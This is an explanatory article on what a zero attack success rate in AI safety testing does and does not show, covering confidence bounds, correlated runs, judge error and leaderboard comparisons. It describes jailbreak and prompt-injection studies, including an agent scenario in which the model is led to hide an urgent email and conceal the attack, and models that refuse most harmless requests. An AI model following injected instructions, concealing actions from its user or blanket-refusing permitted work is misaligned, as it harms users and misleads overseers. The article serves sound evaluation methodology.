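# What a zero attack success rate shows when AI models are compared for safety

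## What is an attack success rate, and how can it come out at zero?

The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attempts to make an AI model misbehave succeed. Testers list harmful outputs or actions, try to get each one from the model, and report the share they obtained. This is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. AI companies publish these results when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models and to show that a new defence works.

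Sometimes attacks that work on several models never work on another. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. They randomly searched combinations of known techniques to find universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. The search found 63 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and experts who put together their own combinations found none for those two models either. Timm and colleagues take this as a sign of greater robustness to common attacks, but add that it "does not guarantee security". How strongly a zero supports a conclusion about safety depends on what happened during each attempt.

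### One attempt, from goal to score

An attempt begins with an attack goal, the harmful output or action the attacker wants. The goal is usually a written request for a chatbot, and an action for an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as email or a code editor. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built 41 agent scenarios for a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent email, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

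The attacker then builds an attack around the goal. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by a system's primary user to get around restrictions on its outputs. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads while doing the user's task, such as the fake marketing message in the email scenario, and hopes the model will follow them. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection.

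Attacks also differ in how the attacker develops them. A static attack stays the same whatever the target does, while in an adaptive attack the attacker tries something, looks at how the target responds and revises the attack. The model on which the attacker develops an attack is its source model. An attack that is then used unchanged on a different model is a transfer attack.

The target is the model plus any filters and settings around it. The settings include the developer's standing instructions and how random the model's answers are. Dziemian and colleagues switched off reasoning mode for most of their models, so their rates describe those models with reasoning off. A provider may also run an API-level filter, which checks inputs or outputs separately from the model's own refusals. The model may comply, refuse or misunderstand the request, or a filter may block the request before the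 model receives it.

Next a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a simple rule (such as a search for stock refusal phrases) or another model. In 32 of the 41 competition scenarios, an attack had to satisfy two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on several criteria, which always included how well the answer concealed the attack. An attempt passed only if it scored above 7 on every criterion. In those scenarios, an agent that took the harmful action and then told the user about it would count as withstanding the attack.

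Last, the testers add up the verdicts, and they have several ways of doing so. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common one:

ASR = (goals with at least one attempt judged successful) ÷ (all goals tried)

By this measure, a goal that the attacker achieved once in ten attempts counts as much as a goal achieved every time. Dziemian and colleagues instead divide successes by attempts. They report 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, a rate of 3.2%, with individual models between 0.5% and 8.5%. Participants sent only 67,634 of those attempts to the judges, and dividing by that number gives a rate of 12.8%. If one success is enough to call a model vulnerable, all 13 models were vulnerable.

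Timm and colleagues report zeros for a different measure, the number of universal jailbreaks. They call a jailbreak universal when it achieves more than 75% of the goals in at least one domain. A model's count would stay at zero even if an attack achieved 60% of the goals in every domain.

### The measured rate and what it estimates

All these figures describe a finished test, with its particular goals, attempts and judge. Most readers want to know how often attacks of this kind would succeed on goals of this kind. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this wider quantity the attack success probability and treat the measured rate as an estimate of it. They compare this with a clinical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new drug survive three years, the percentage describes only those patients, and a doctor who prescribes the drug is inferring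 from them how other patients will do.

NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for evaluation, makes a similar distinction for ordinary AI benchmarks. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

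For attacks, Chouldechova and colleagues pin down the wider quantity with three components, which together they call a probabilistic threat model:

- The success criterion, *s*, settles which responses count as harmful. It is an ideal standard, such as an expert's considered reading of a company's policy.
- The distribution of goals, *D*, settles which harmful requests matter and in what proportions.
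- The attack conditions, *C*, cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints, including whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target itself.

With one attempt per goal, the attack success probability is the chance that attacking a goal drawn at random from *D* under conditions *C* produces a response that meets *s*. With ten attempts per goal, it is the chance that at least one of the ten responses meets *s*, which is usually higher. A real test approximates *s* with a fallible judge, *D* with a finite list of requests, and *C* with one attack method and one budget.

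Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a fair comparison of rates. One, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates must measure the same quantity. For example, they cite Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for an older one on the same model. For the 89%, a goal counted as achieved if the best of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% was based on a single response per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Comparing one model's zero from one attempt per goal with another model's 20% from fifty attempts per goal has the same defect.

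The other requirement is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure what it is meant to measure. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's can create a difference between two equally vulnerable models. The list of goals can also make a rate inaccurate. In one published set of ten forbidden requests about politics, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose answer would clearly break the policy in question, seven borderline cases and two harmless ones. Borderline and harmless requests inflate a success rate, while a list of requests so blatant that any recent model refuses them would push it towards zero.

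These requirements apply to red teaming that produces numbers for comparison. A team that just wants to show that a failure is possible needs only one good example.

### Where a zero can come from

Suppose testers develop an attack on Model A and then run it once for each of 50 goals on Models A, B and C. The judge counts 18 successes on A, 4 on B and none on C. The table uses invented figures to show what could have happened on C at each step. Each row is a separate scenario in which the judge counts no successes on C.

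| Step | Model A (18 of 50) | Model B (4 of 50) | Model C (0 of 50) | Explanation of C's zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 50 | 50 | 50, with a true success rate of 2% | Too few attempts |
| Choice of attack | Developed on A | Carries over in part | Does not carry over, though an attack fitted to C would work | Attack built for another model |
| Delivery | None blocked | None blocked | All 50 blocked before C reads them | Filtering |
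| Response to harmful requests | 32 refusals | 46 refusals | 50 refusals, which hold up under new attacks | Robust refusal |
| Response to 50 harmless requests | 1 refusal | 2 refusals | 45 refusals | Blanket refusal |
| Carrying out the task | 18 completed | 4 completed | 11 begun, none completed | Inability |
| Judging | 18 real successes, 18 counted | 4 real, 4 counted | 9 real, none counted | Judge error |

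A reader who sees only the headline figure is likely to assume that the model robustly refuses. Filtering also protects people, but the filter is part of the provider's service, so the protection is lost if somebody runs the model without it. If there were too few attempts, C has a real weakness that the test missed by chance. At a true success rate of 2%, fifty independent attempts will all fail more than a third of the time. Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a filter may stop most requests and the judge may fail to count the rest as successes.

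Published tests include examples of most of these. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 goals on each of three models, using a jailbreak that hides the request inside layers of fiction. A trained classifier counted no successes in the 150 cases, while a language model acting as judge counted 56 (37.3%). They point out that the disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong; finding out requires independent labels for the individual responses.

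Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but did not transfer to any closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps its weights private. Running them against the same closed models should give a success rate near zero, even though participants in the competition broke every one of those models with other attacks. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by NIST's AI centre on the same data, attacks developed on the more robust models were likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. The failure of attacks developed on a weak model is therefore poor evidence of how robust a stronger model is.

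*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of prompts written in unusual text encodings, gives an example of blanket refusal. With one encoding, the judge recorded one model as refusing all 100 harmful prompts and 90 of 100 harmless ones. A test with only the harmful prompts would have made that model look perfectly safe.

The rate can also be zero because the attacker's tools failed. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, tests a program that improves its injections by trial and error. For most pairs of model and defence, the program never earned any reward, so it had no signal to learn from. The paper does not count these zeros as a success, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". NIST warns more generally that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit.

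### Why zero differs from 7%

A rate of 7% is some evidence that the test worked. If the successes are genuine, the attack can succeed, some requests reached the model, the model could produce the harmful output, and the judge could recognise it. Anyone who doubts this can read the successful responses. A rate of zero establishes none of these points, and there are no successful responses to check.

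An attack success rate of 0% can badly mislead readers, who tend to take it to mean that a model has no flaw, while they take 7% to mean a flaw of a certain size. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

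The attacks had changed in between, while the defences stayed the same. A success rate, even zero, measures how a particular attack performs against a particular target. Similarly, Kaur (2026) says in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that testers can change a harm rate without changing the model, by altering how they elicit harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker or the sampling.

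Kaur also shows when a failed attack is evidence that a model is safe. An attack campaign might succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure doesn't change the odds, whether it breaks nearly every model or almost none.

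## How high could the true rate be after zero successes?

A test without a single success still limits how high the true success rate can plausibly be, because a high rate would probably have produced at least one. Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and so on:

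chance of no success in n attempts = (1 − p)^n

The chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.5% if the true success rate is 10%, 36% if it is 2%, and 95% if it is 0.1%. Fifty failures therefore nearly rule out a rate of 10% but are the normal result at a rate of 0.1%.

A tester can turn the formula around and look for the rate at which such a run of failures becomes implausible. The customary cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

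upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After zero successes in 50 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 5.8%. If the true rate were 5.8%, one such test in twenty would end without a success, and at higher rates even fewer would. The 95% means that, over many tests, this method gives a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this model has a 95% chance of a true rate below 5.8%. That claim would also need an assumption about which rates were likely before the test.

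### The rule of three

For small rates, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

| Result | Exact upper bound | 3/n | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 74% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | practically none |

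The shortcut comes from medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983 as *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* It was meant for cases such as a surgeon with a perfect record or a vaccine trial without major side effects. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the shortcut to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limits on the true rate of these complications ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. On that evidence, they called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend an operation based on a single study.

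Kaur applies the same arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a test with no successful attacks gives an upper bound of 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. These bounds are useful for common failures but weak for rare ones. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts would still have a 59% chance of producing none on 520 prompts. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

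If 0 of 30 attempts succeed against one model and 0 of 300 against another, the upper bounds on their true success rates are 9.5% and 1.0%. The difference comes entirely from the number of attempts, so the larger bound does not mean the first model is worse. Telling two models with low rates apart takes far more attempts than putting a bound on either rate.

### Why the usual margin of error is zero

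Most published error bars come from a different formula. It takes the observed rate r and adds and subtracts

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

When r is zero, the margin is also zero, however many attempts the test had. This is because the formula estimates how much results vary from test to test using the observed results, and these don't vary if every attempt failed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives this as the clearest case of a wider problem. The formula works poorly on small benchmarks because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

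Two common refinements to the margin of error do not help when no attack succeeds. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much they differ, but samples drawn from all zeros are also all zeros. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, reports that its bootstrap interval runs from 0.0 to 0.0 where no attack succeeded, and gives the exact upper limit of 3.6% instead. The other refinement corrects the margin for groups of related questions by adding up products of the results' distances from the average, and those distances are all zero when every attack fails.

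Three methods do give a sensible answer:

- The exact or Clopper–Pearson interval uses the calculation above, asking which true rates would make the observed result too unlikely.
- The Wilson interval keeps the bell-curve approximation but works out the margin from each candidate true rate instead of the observed one. With no successes, its upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84).
- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results.

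The table applies them to 0 of 50. The last two rows use invented priors, one favourable to the model and one unfavourable.

| Method | Upper limit for 0 of 50 |
|---|---|
| Usual plus-or-minus formula | 0% |
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 5.8% |
| Exact, two-sided 95% | 7.1% |
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 7.1% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 5.7% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior (more weight near 0% and 100%) | 3.8% |
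| Bayesian, prior worth 1 success in 100 earlier attempts | 2.0% |
| Bayesian, prior worth 2 successes in 20 earlier attempts | 6.7% |

The Bayesian limits in the table are one-sided, meaning that 95% of the probability lies below them.

The bounds of 5.8% and 7.1% are both labelled 95%, but the first is one-sided and the second is two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, but no rate can be below zero, so the allowance at the lower end goes unused. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a help page for statistics software, notes that the interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence. For 0 of 100, the one-sided bound is 3.0% and the two-sided bound is 3.6%. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that manage computer networks, reports a defence that allowed no unsafe action in 240 attack scenarios,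 with a two-sided Wilson limit of 1.58%. The one-sided exact bound for the same data is 1.2%. Either bound is fine as long as the report names the method.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. But their main simulations drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so only a few of the simulated models were as hard to break as those that score zero in safety tests. After zero successes, the exact and Wilson limits barely differ anyway.

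### How much the prior matters

In the table above, changing the prior moves the limit from 2.0% to 6.7% with the same 50 failures. Reasonable priors lead to similar answers when there are plenty of successes and failures. But when there are no successes, the data rule out high rates and do little to distinguish one low rate from another, so the limit depends heavily on the prior.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An older contrast agent for X-ray imaging caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead began with an expected risk equal to the old agent's, and a 95% chance that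 the new agent's risk was less than five times that. After the 167 patients, their upper limit was 0.11%.

Statisticians use several supposedly neutral priors, and these give different upper limits on the true rate. Winkler and colleagues found that for 0 of 167 patients the limits range from almost zero to 1.8%. For 0 of 20, the highest is 13.3%. The symmetrical priors they examined also put half the probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a contrast agent.

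People can reasonably disagree about the prior for an attack success rate. A developer might cite the low rates of an earlier model. A critic might answer that Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences whose reported rates had been near zero. The exact bound doesn't need a prior, so it makes a good headline figure. Anyone who uses past experience to claim a tighter upper bound should also publish their prior.

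An upper bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the rule-of-three bound was used as the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% if the average of an informed distribution was used instead. The bound gave a higher false-positive rate, which made the disorder seem less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism, because it assumes that every risk is near its worst plausible value at once.

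### Repeated runs of the same goal

The bound depends on the number of independent attempts, which can be much smaller than the total. A model's answers vary from run to run, so testers often run each goal several times. But runs of the same goal tend to end the same way, so twenty refusals of one request are weaker evidence than single refusals of twenty different requests.

The within-goal correlation, written ρ, measures this agreement. It is 0 if runs of the same goal are no more alike than runs of different goals, and 1 if all runs of a goal always have the same outcome. Kaur gives the standard correction, the design effect, for m runs of each goal:

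design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. Suppose a tester tries each of 50 goals 20 times and none of the 1,000 attempts succeeds.

| Within-goal correlation | Design effect | Effective attempts | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (runs are independent) | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 | about 2% |
| 1 (all runs of a goal agree) | 20 | 50 | 5.8% |

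The middle row is approximate because it puts an effective sample size into the formula for independent attempts, which Kaur warns is only a rule of thumb. Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each goal its own success probability, drawn from a flexible curve between 0 and 1. With a correlation of 0.3, it lowers the bound to about 1.0%. The bound also depends on the shape of the curve. If some goals never succeed and the others succeed on about 31% of runs, the correlation is still 0.3 but the bound is 1.8%. A reasonable range for the bound in this example is 1% to 2%, three to six times the figure for independent runs.

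All these bounds are on the share of attempts that succeed. A tester may instead want to bound the share of goals that an attacker achieves at least once in 20 runs. The test then has 50 observations, one per goal, and the bound is 5.8% however correlated the runs on the same goal are. The 3.6% limit in *Depth, Not Breadth* is also calculated per goal. It matches the two-sided limit for 100 goals, although each test made 10,000 attempts.

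Measurements outside safety testing suggest that the correction is often large:

- *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied which people language models name in their answers, with 20 runs per prompt. The correlation was 0.258, so 2,400 runs were worth 407 independent ones.
- On a programming benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95.
- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate the same item ten times. The ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

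Repeating the same goals soon stops helping. However many times the tester runs a goal, those runs count as at most 1/ρ independent attempts. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 3.3 attempts per goal, or 167 for 50 goals, so the same shortcut gives a bound no lower than 1.8%. The tester can keep lowering the bound by adding goals.

The extreme case occurs at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word every time. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at this setting and found almost no variation between runs. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the error bars about 5.5 times too narrow. Runs can also be nearly identical without that setting. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) resent unchanged questions to a model that returns decisions instead of text, after confirming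 that it could answer them correctly. Only 4 of 2,388 calls were answered wrongly. To calculate error bars, they resampled the 71 scenarios whole so that related questions stayed together.

Different goals can also be related, since benchmark builders often write many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of just 0.1 within each template, Kaur's formula gives an effective sample size that is 29% of the nominal one.

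In an adaptive attack, an expert might send a hundred messages, basing each on the reply to the last. Kaur counts them as one trial because they all belong to a single search. One failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds. Five independent failures lower that bound to 45%.

### The correlation has to come from somewhere else

A tester cannot estimate the correlation when every attack has failed. The estimate compares how much results differ between goals with how much they differ between runs of the same goal, and here both differences are zero. The 1,000 failed attacks could come from a model with the same tiny weakness on every goal, or from a model with 3% of goals on which the attack always succeeds, none of them among the 50 tested. The second model's true rate is ten times the 0.3% bound for independent runs, and it would still show zero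 successes in 22% of such tests.

The correlation must therefore be estimated from models that attackers did break. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a beta-binomial model to the results of three kinds of attack, using 159 harmful requests against Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. Under the beta-binomial model, which has parameters α and β, the correlation equals 1/(α + β + 1). The paper reports that common jailbreaks often have α below 1 and β below 2, which implies a correlation above 0.25. With 20 runs per goal, the design effect would then be above 5.75.

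This number may not apply to more resistant models, because both models it came from were easy to break. With 1,000 attempts per request, the attacks achieved between 72% and 100% of the goals. For a model that resists nearly everything, most goals may be impossible and a few easy. Feng and colleagues allow for this by extending their statistical model to give some goals a success probability of exactly zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* needed the same extension because its data included some goals that were achieved on nearly every attempt, others that were achieved rarely, and many that were never achieved in 100 attempts. It is therefore safest to report the bound for full agreement (5.8% in the example) next to any lower figure, and to say which correlation the lower figure assumes.

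### Goals, attacks and settings outside the test

Even a correct bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. It assumes that the test's goals are a random sample of the goals that matter, but benchmark builders usually choose them by hand. Kaur argues that more attempts cannot fix this. If a model fails only on a kind of request that is rare in the test but common in use, a test with no failures is compatible with almost any failure rate in use. Kaur also compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

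The result depends just as much on the attack. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 single-message jailbreaks on six models. Four of the models refused them all, which gives each of the four an upper bound of 3.0%. Attacks spread over several messages then succeeded against the same four models at rates from 5% to 76%. Nguyen and colleagues kept the model, the 50 goals and the judge the same, and found that one attack achieved none of the goals while another achieved 30%.

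The difference can be smaller and still matter. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), two standard prompt injections each failed in all 144 test cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gives a two-sided Wilson upper limit of 2.6%. A third standard injection succeeded 3.4% of the time. The 2.6% limit was valid for each of the first two attacks, but not for prompt injection in general.

Settings matter for the same reason. A test at temperature 0 covers one answer per request, while users of the same model at an ordinary setting may get many different ones. The number of tries matters too. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, without a jailbreak, their language-model judge counted no successes. When they sent each request 100 times at the same temperature, the judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the responses were incoherent or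 off topic, so judging errors may explain part of that figure. The two results are compatible, because the first test puts the success rate of a single try at no more than 5.8%, and a rate of about 0.7% per try on every request would be enough to produce the second.

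## Can models at or near zero be ranked?

Two models can each withstand 100 attack attempts even though the attack's true success rate is 0.1% against one and 2% against the other. This is a floor effect, which occurs when a test is so hard for the attacker that different models all score at or near zero.

The table shows an example from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, using scores from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), where 1.00 is a perfect safety score. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests about severe harms. HarmBench has 400 requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. HELM sends the HarmBench requests without jailbreaks.

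| Model | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Llama 4 Maverick is 0.01 behind GPT-5 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.32 behind on HarmBench. DeepSeek R1 scores slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleSafetyTests but far lower on HarmBench.

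### Five successes against none

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts on each of two models. Five succeed against the first model and none against the second. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the two models were equally vulnerable. Five successes scattered at random over the 200 attempts would all land on the first model about 3% of the time, and all on the second equally often. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With six successes instead of five, it would be 0.029.

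The number of successes needed for a significant difference hardly depends on the number of attempts. If both models get the same number of attempts, and at least 25 each, it always takes six successes against none. More attempts help because a smaller difference in rate is then significant, since six successes are 6% of 100 attempts but only 0.6% of 1,000.

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. The table assumes 100 attempts on each model and a true success rate of zero for one of them.

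| True rate of the other model | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 8% | 82% |
| 10% | 94% |

Testers would therefore usually fail to distinguish a model that attackers can break 5% of the time from one that they can never break. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true attack success rate of 1%, testers would need about 790 attempts on each model.

### Perfect scores by luck

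When testers compare many models, some can score zero by chance. Suppose twenty models all have a true attack success rate of 1%, and testers make 100 attempts on each. On average, about seven models will score zero, seven will have one success, four will have two, and one or two will have more. A leaderboard would show seven models tied for first place, and readers could easily mistake them for a safer group. If the testers repeated the whole test, only two or three of those seven would probably score zero again.

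Comparing twenty models with each other involves 190 pairs. If the models are equally safe and a test produces a false difference 5% of the time, it will produce nine or ten false differences on average. Fisher's test makes fewer such errors when successful attacks are rare, but the risk still grows with the number of pairs. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With this correction, a model would need at least 13 successful attacks in 100 attempts to differ significantly from a model with none in 100.

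Choosing the best scorer after seeing the results exaggerates its safety. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured this with HELM's HarmBench results for 44 models. They divided the requests into five parts, each covering different categories of harm, and picked the model with the fewest harmful answers on each part. The average harm rate of these models on the parts used to pick them was 0.0%. When they instead picked each model using the other four parts, the average harm rate on the remaining part was 11.3%. Luck explains only some of the gap, which shrank to about three percentage points when they split the requests at random. Most of the gap arose because models that were safe in some categories were less safe in others. Over all 393 requests in the analysis, the lowest harm rate of any model was 3.3%.

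Bhatti and Vaddina also looked at how often models swap places in the ranking from one attack to another. These swaps don't show that each model resists different attacks, because random simulations without any such differences produced more swaps than the real data.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

In a July 2026 paper, Kaur estimated how well existing test sets can distinguish a safer model from a less safe one. The less safe model had an assumed harm rate of 8%, 2.5%, 1% or 0.3%, and the safer model had half that rate. Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons for each combination of test size and harm rates. Each simulation drew a random number of harmful outputs for each model, then applied a one-sided test for a difference between two proportions at the 5% level.

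The table gives the power when the rates are 1% and 0.5%. The last two columns show what Kaur calls false certification, the chance that a model with the stated harm rate produces no harmful output.

| Test set | Prompts | Power, 1% against 0.5% | False certification at 1% | False certification at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
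| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | practically none | 12.2% |

Half of the eight test sets Kaur examined had adequate statistical power at a harm rate of 8%, but none reached the usual target of 80% power at a harm rate of 1%. Reaching that target would take 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

These power figures are probably too high for the smaller sets, because Kaur's test relies on a large-sample approximation. With 250 prompts per model, the difference between three harmful outputs and none is significant under Kaur's test (p = 0.04) but not under a one-sided Fisher test (p = 0.12).

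If a model gives no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts, that is strong evidence against a 1% harm rate. But a comparison of two models on the same prompts has less than a one-in-four chance of detecting that one has half the harm rate of the other.

Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours a lower rate over a higher one:

evidence ratio = [(1 − lower rate) ÷ (1 − higher rate)]^n

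The ratio is how many times more likely it is that all n attacks fail at the lower success rate than at the higher one. Readers can check the formula with rates of 0.5% and 1%.

| Clean attempts | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.5% | Evidence for 0.5% over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 5.0% | 22.3% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 595 | 0.25% | 5.1% | 20 to 1 |

A run of 299 attacks with no successes is enough to rule out a 1% success rate at 95% confidence, but it takes 595 attacks with no successes to favor a rate of 0.5% over 1% by 20 to 1. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would produce that result in only one test out of twenty.

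Kaur's formula requires 458 clean prompts for 10-to-1 evidence of a halved rate if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts out undecided and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs 100-to-1 evidence, which takes 915 clean prompts at 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%. If the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean prompts provide less than 2-to-1 evidence.

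The same method shows that zero harmful outputs and one harmful output provide similar evidence about a model's attack success rate. With 520 prompts, zero harmful outputs favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by 13.7 to 1, and one harmful output favours it by 6.8 to 1. A leaderboard would rank the two results differently even though both support the lower rate. Neither result is strong evidence for choosing between 0.05% and 0.1%. Zero harmful outputs favour the lower rate by 1.3 to 1, and one harmful output favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1.

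Kaur based the assumed harm rates on published estimates, and says the exact percentages depend on them. The test sets also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests, used to find models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. The figures show what tests of these sizes could detect, and do not rank the test sets by quality. The calculations also assume that prompts are independent, so more prompts would be needed if they were related.

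### Why a perfect record gets no finite score

Some researchers score models with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives more credit for passing difficult items than easy ones. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each AI model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty z:

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − z))

In a safety test, passing usually means refusing a harmful request. The software looks for the value of θ that makes the model's results most likely. If the model has both passes and failures, a very high θ would make the failures implausible and a very low θ would make the passes implausible, so the best value lies in between. If the model has no failures, every increase in θ makes its results more likely, so the best value is infinite.

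In Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* analysis, which covers 81 models and 400 items from the HELM leaderboard, one model had the same result on every item. Its score, θ, is therefore unbounded, and the chart places it at the edge of the scale. The lab labels both HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests as saturated. The problem is worse for BOLD, which tests whether models continue ordinary text in a toxic way. In the lab's *BOLD* analysis, 10 of 42 models had the same result on all 994 items and so have no finite score, and the fitting procedure did not converge. The lab still does not label BOLD as saturated.

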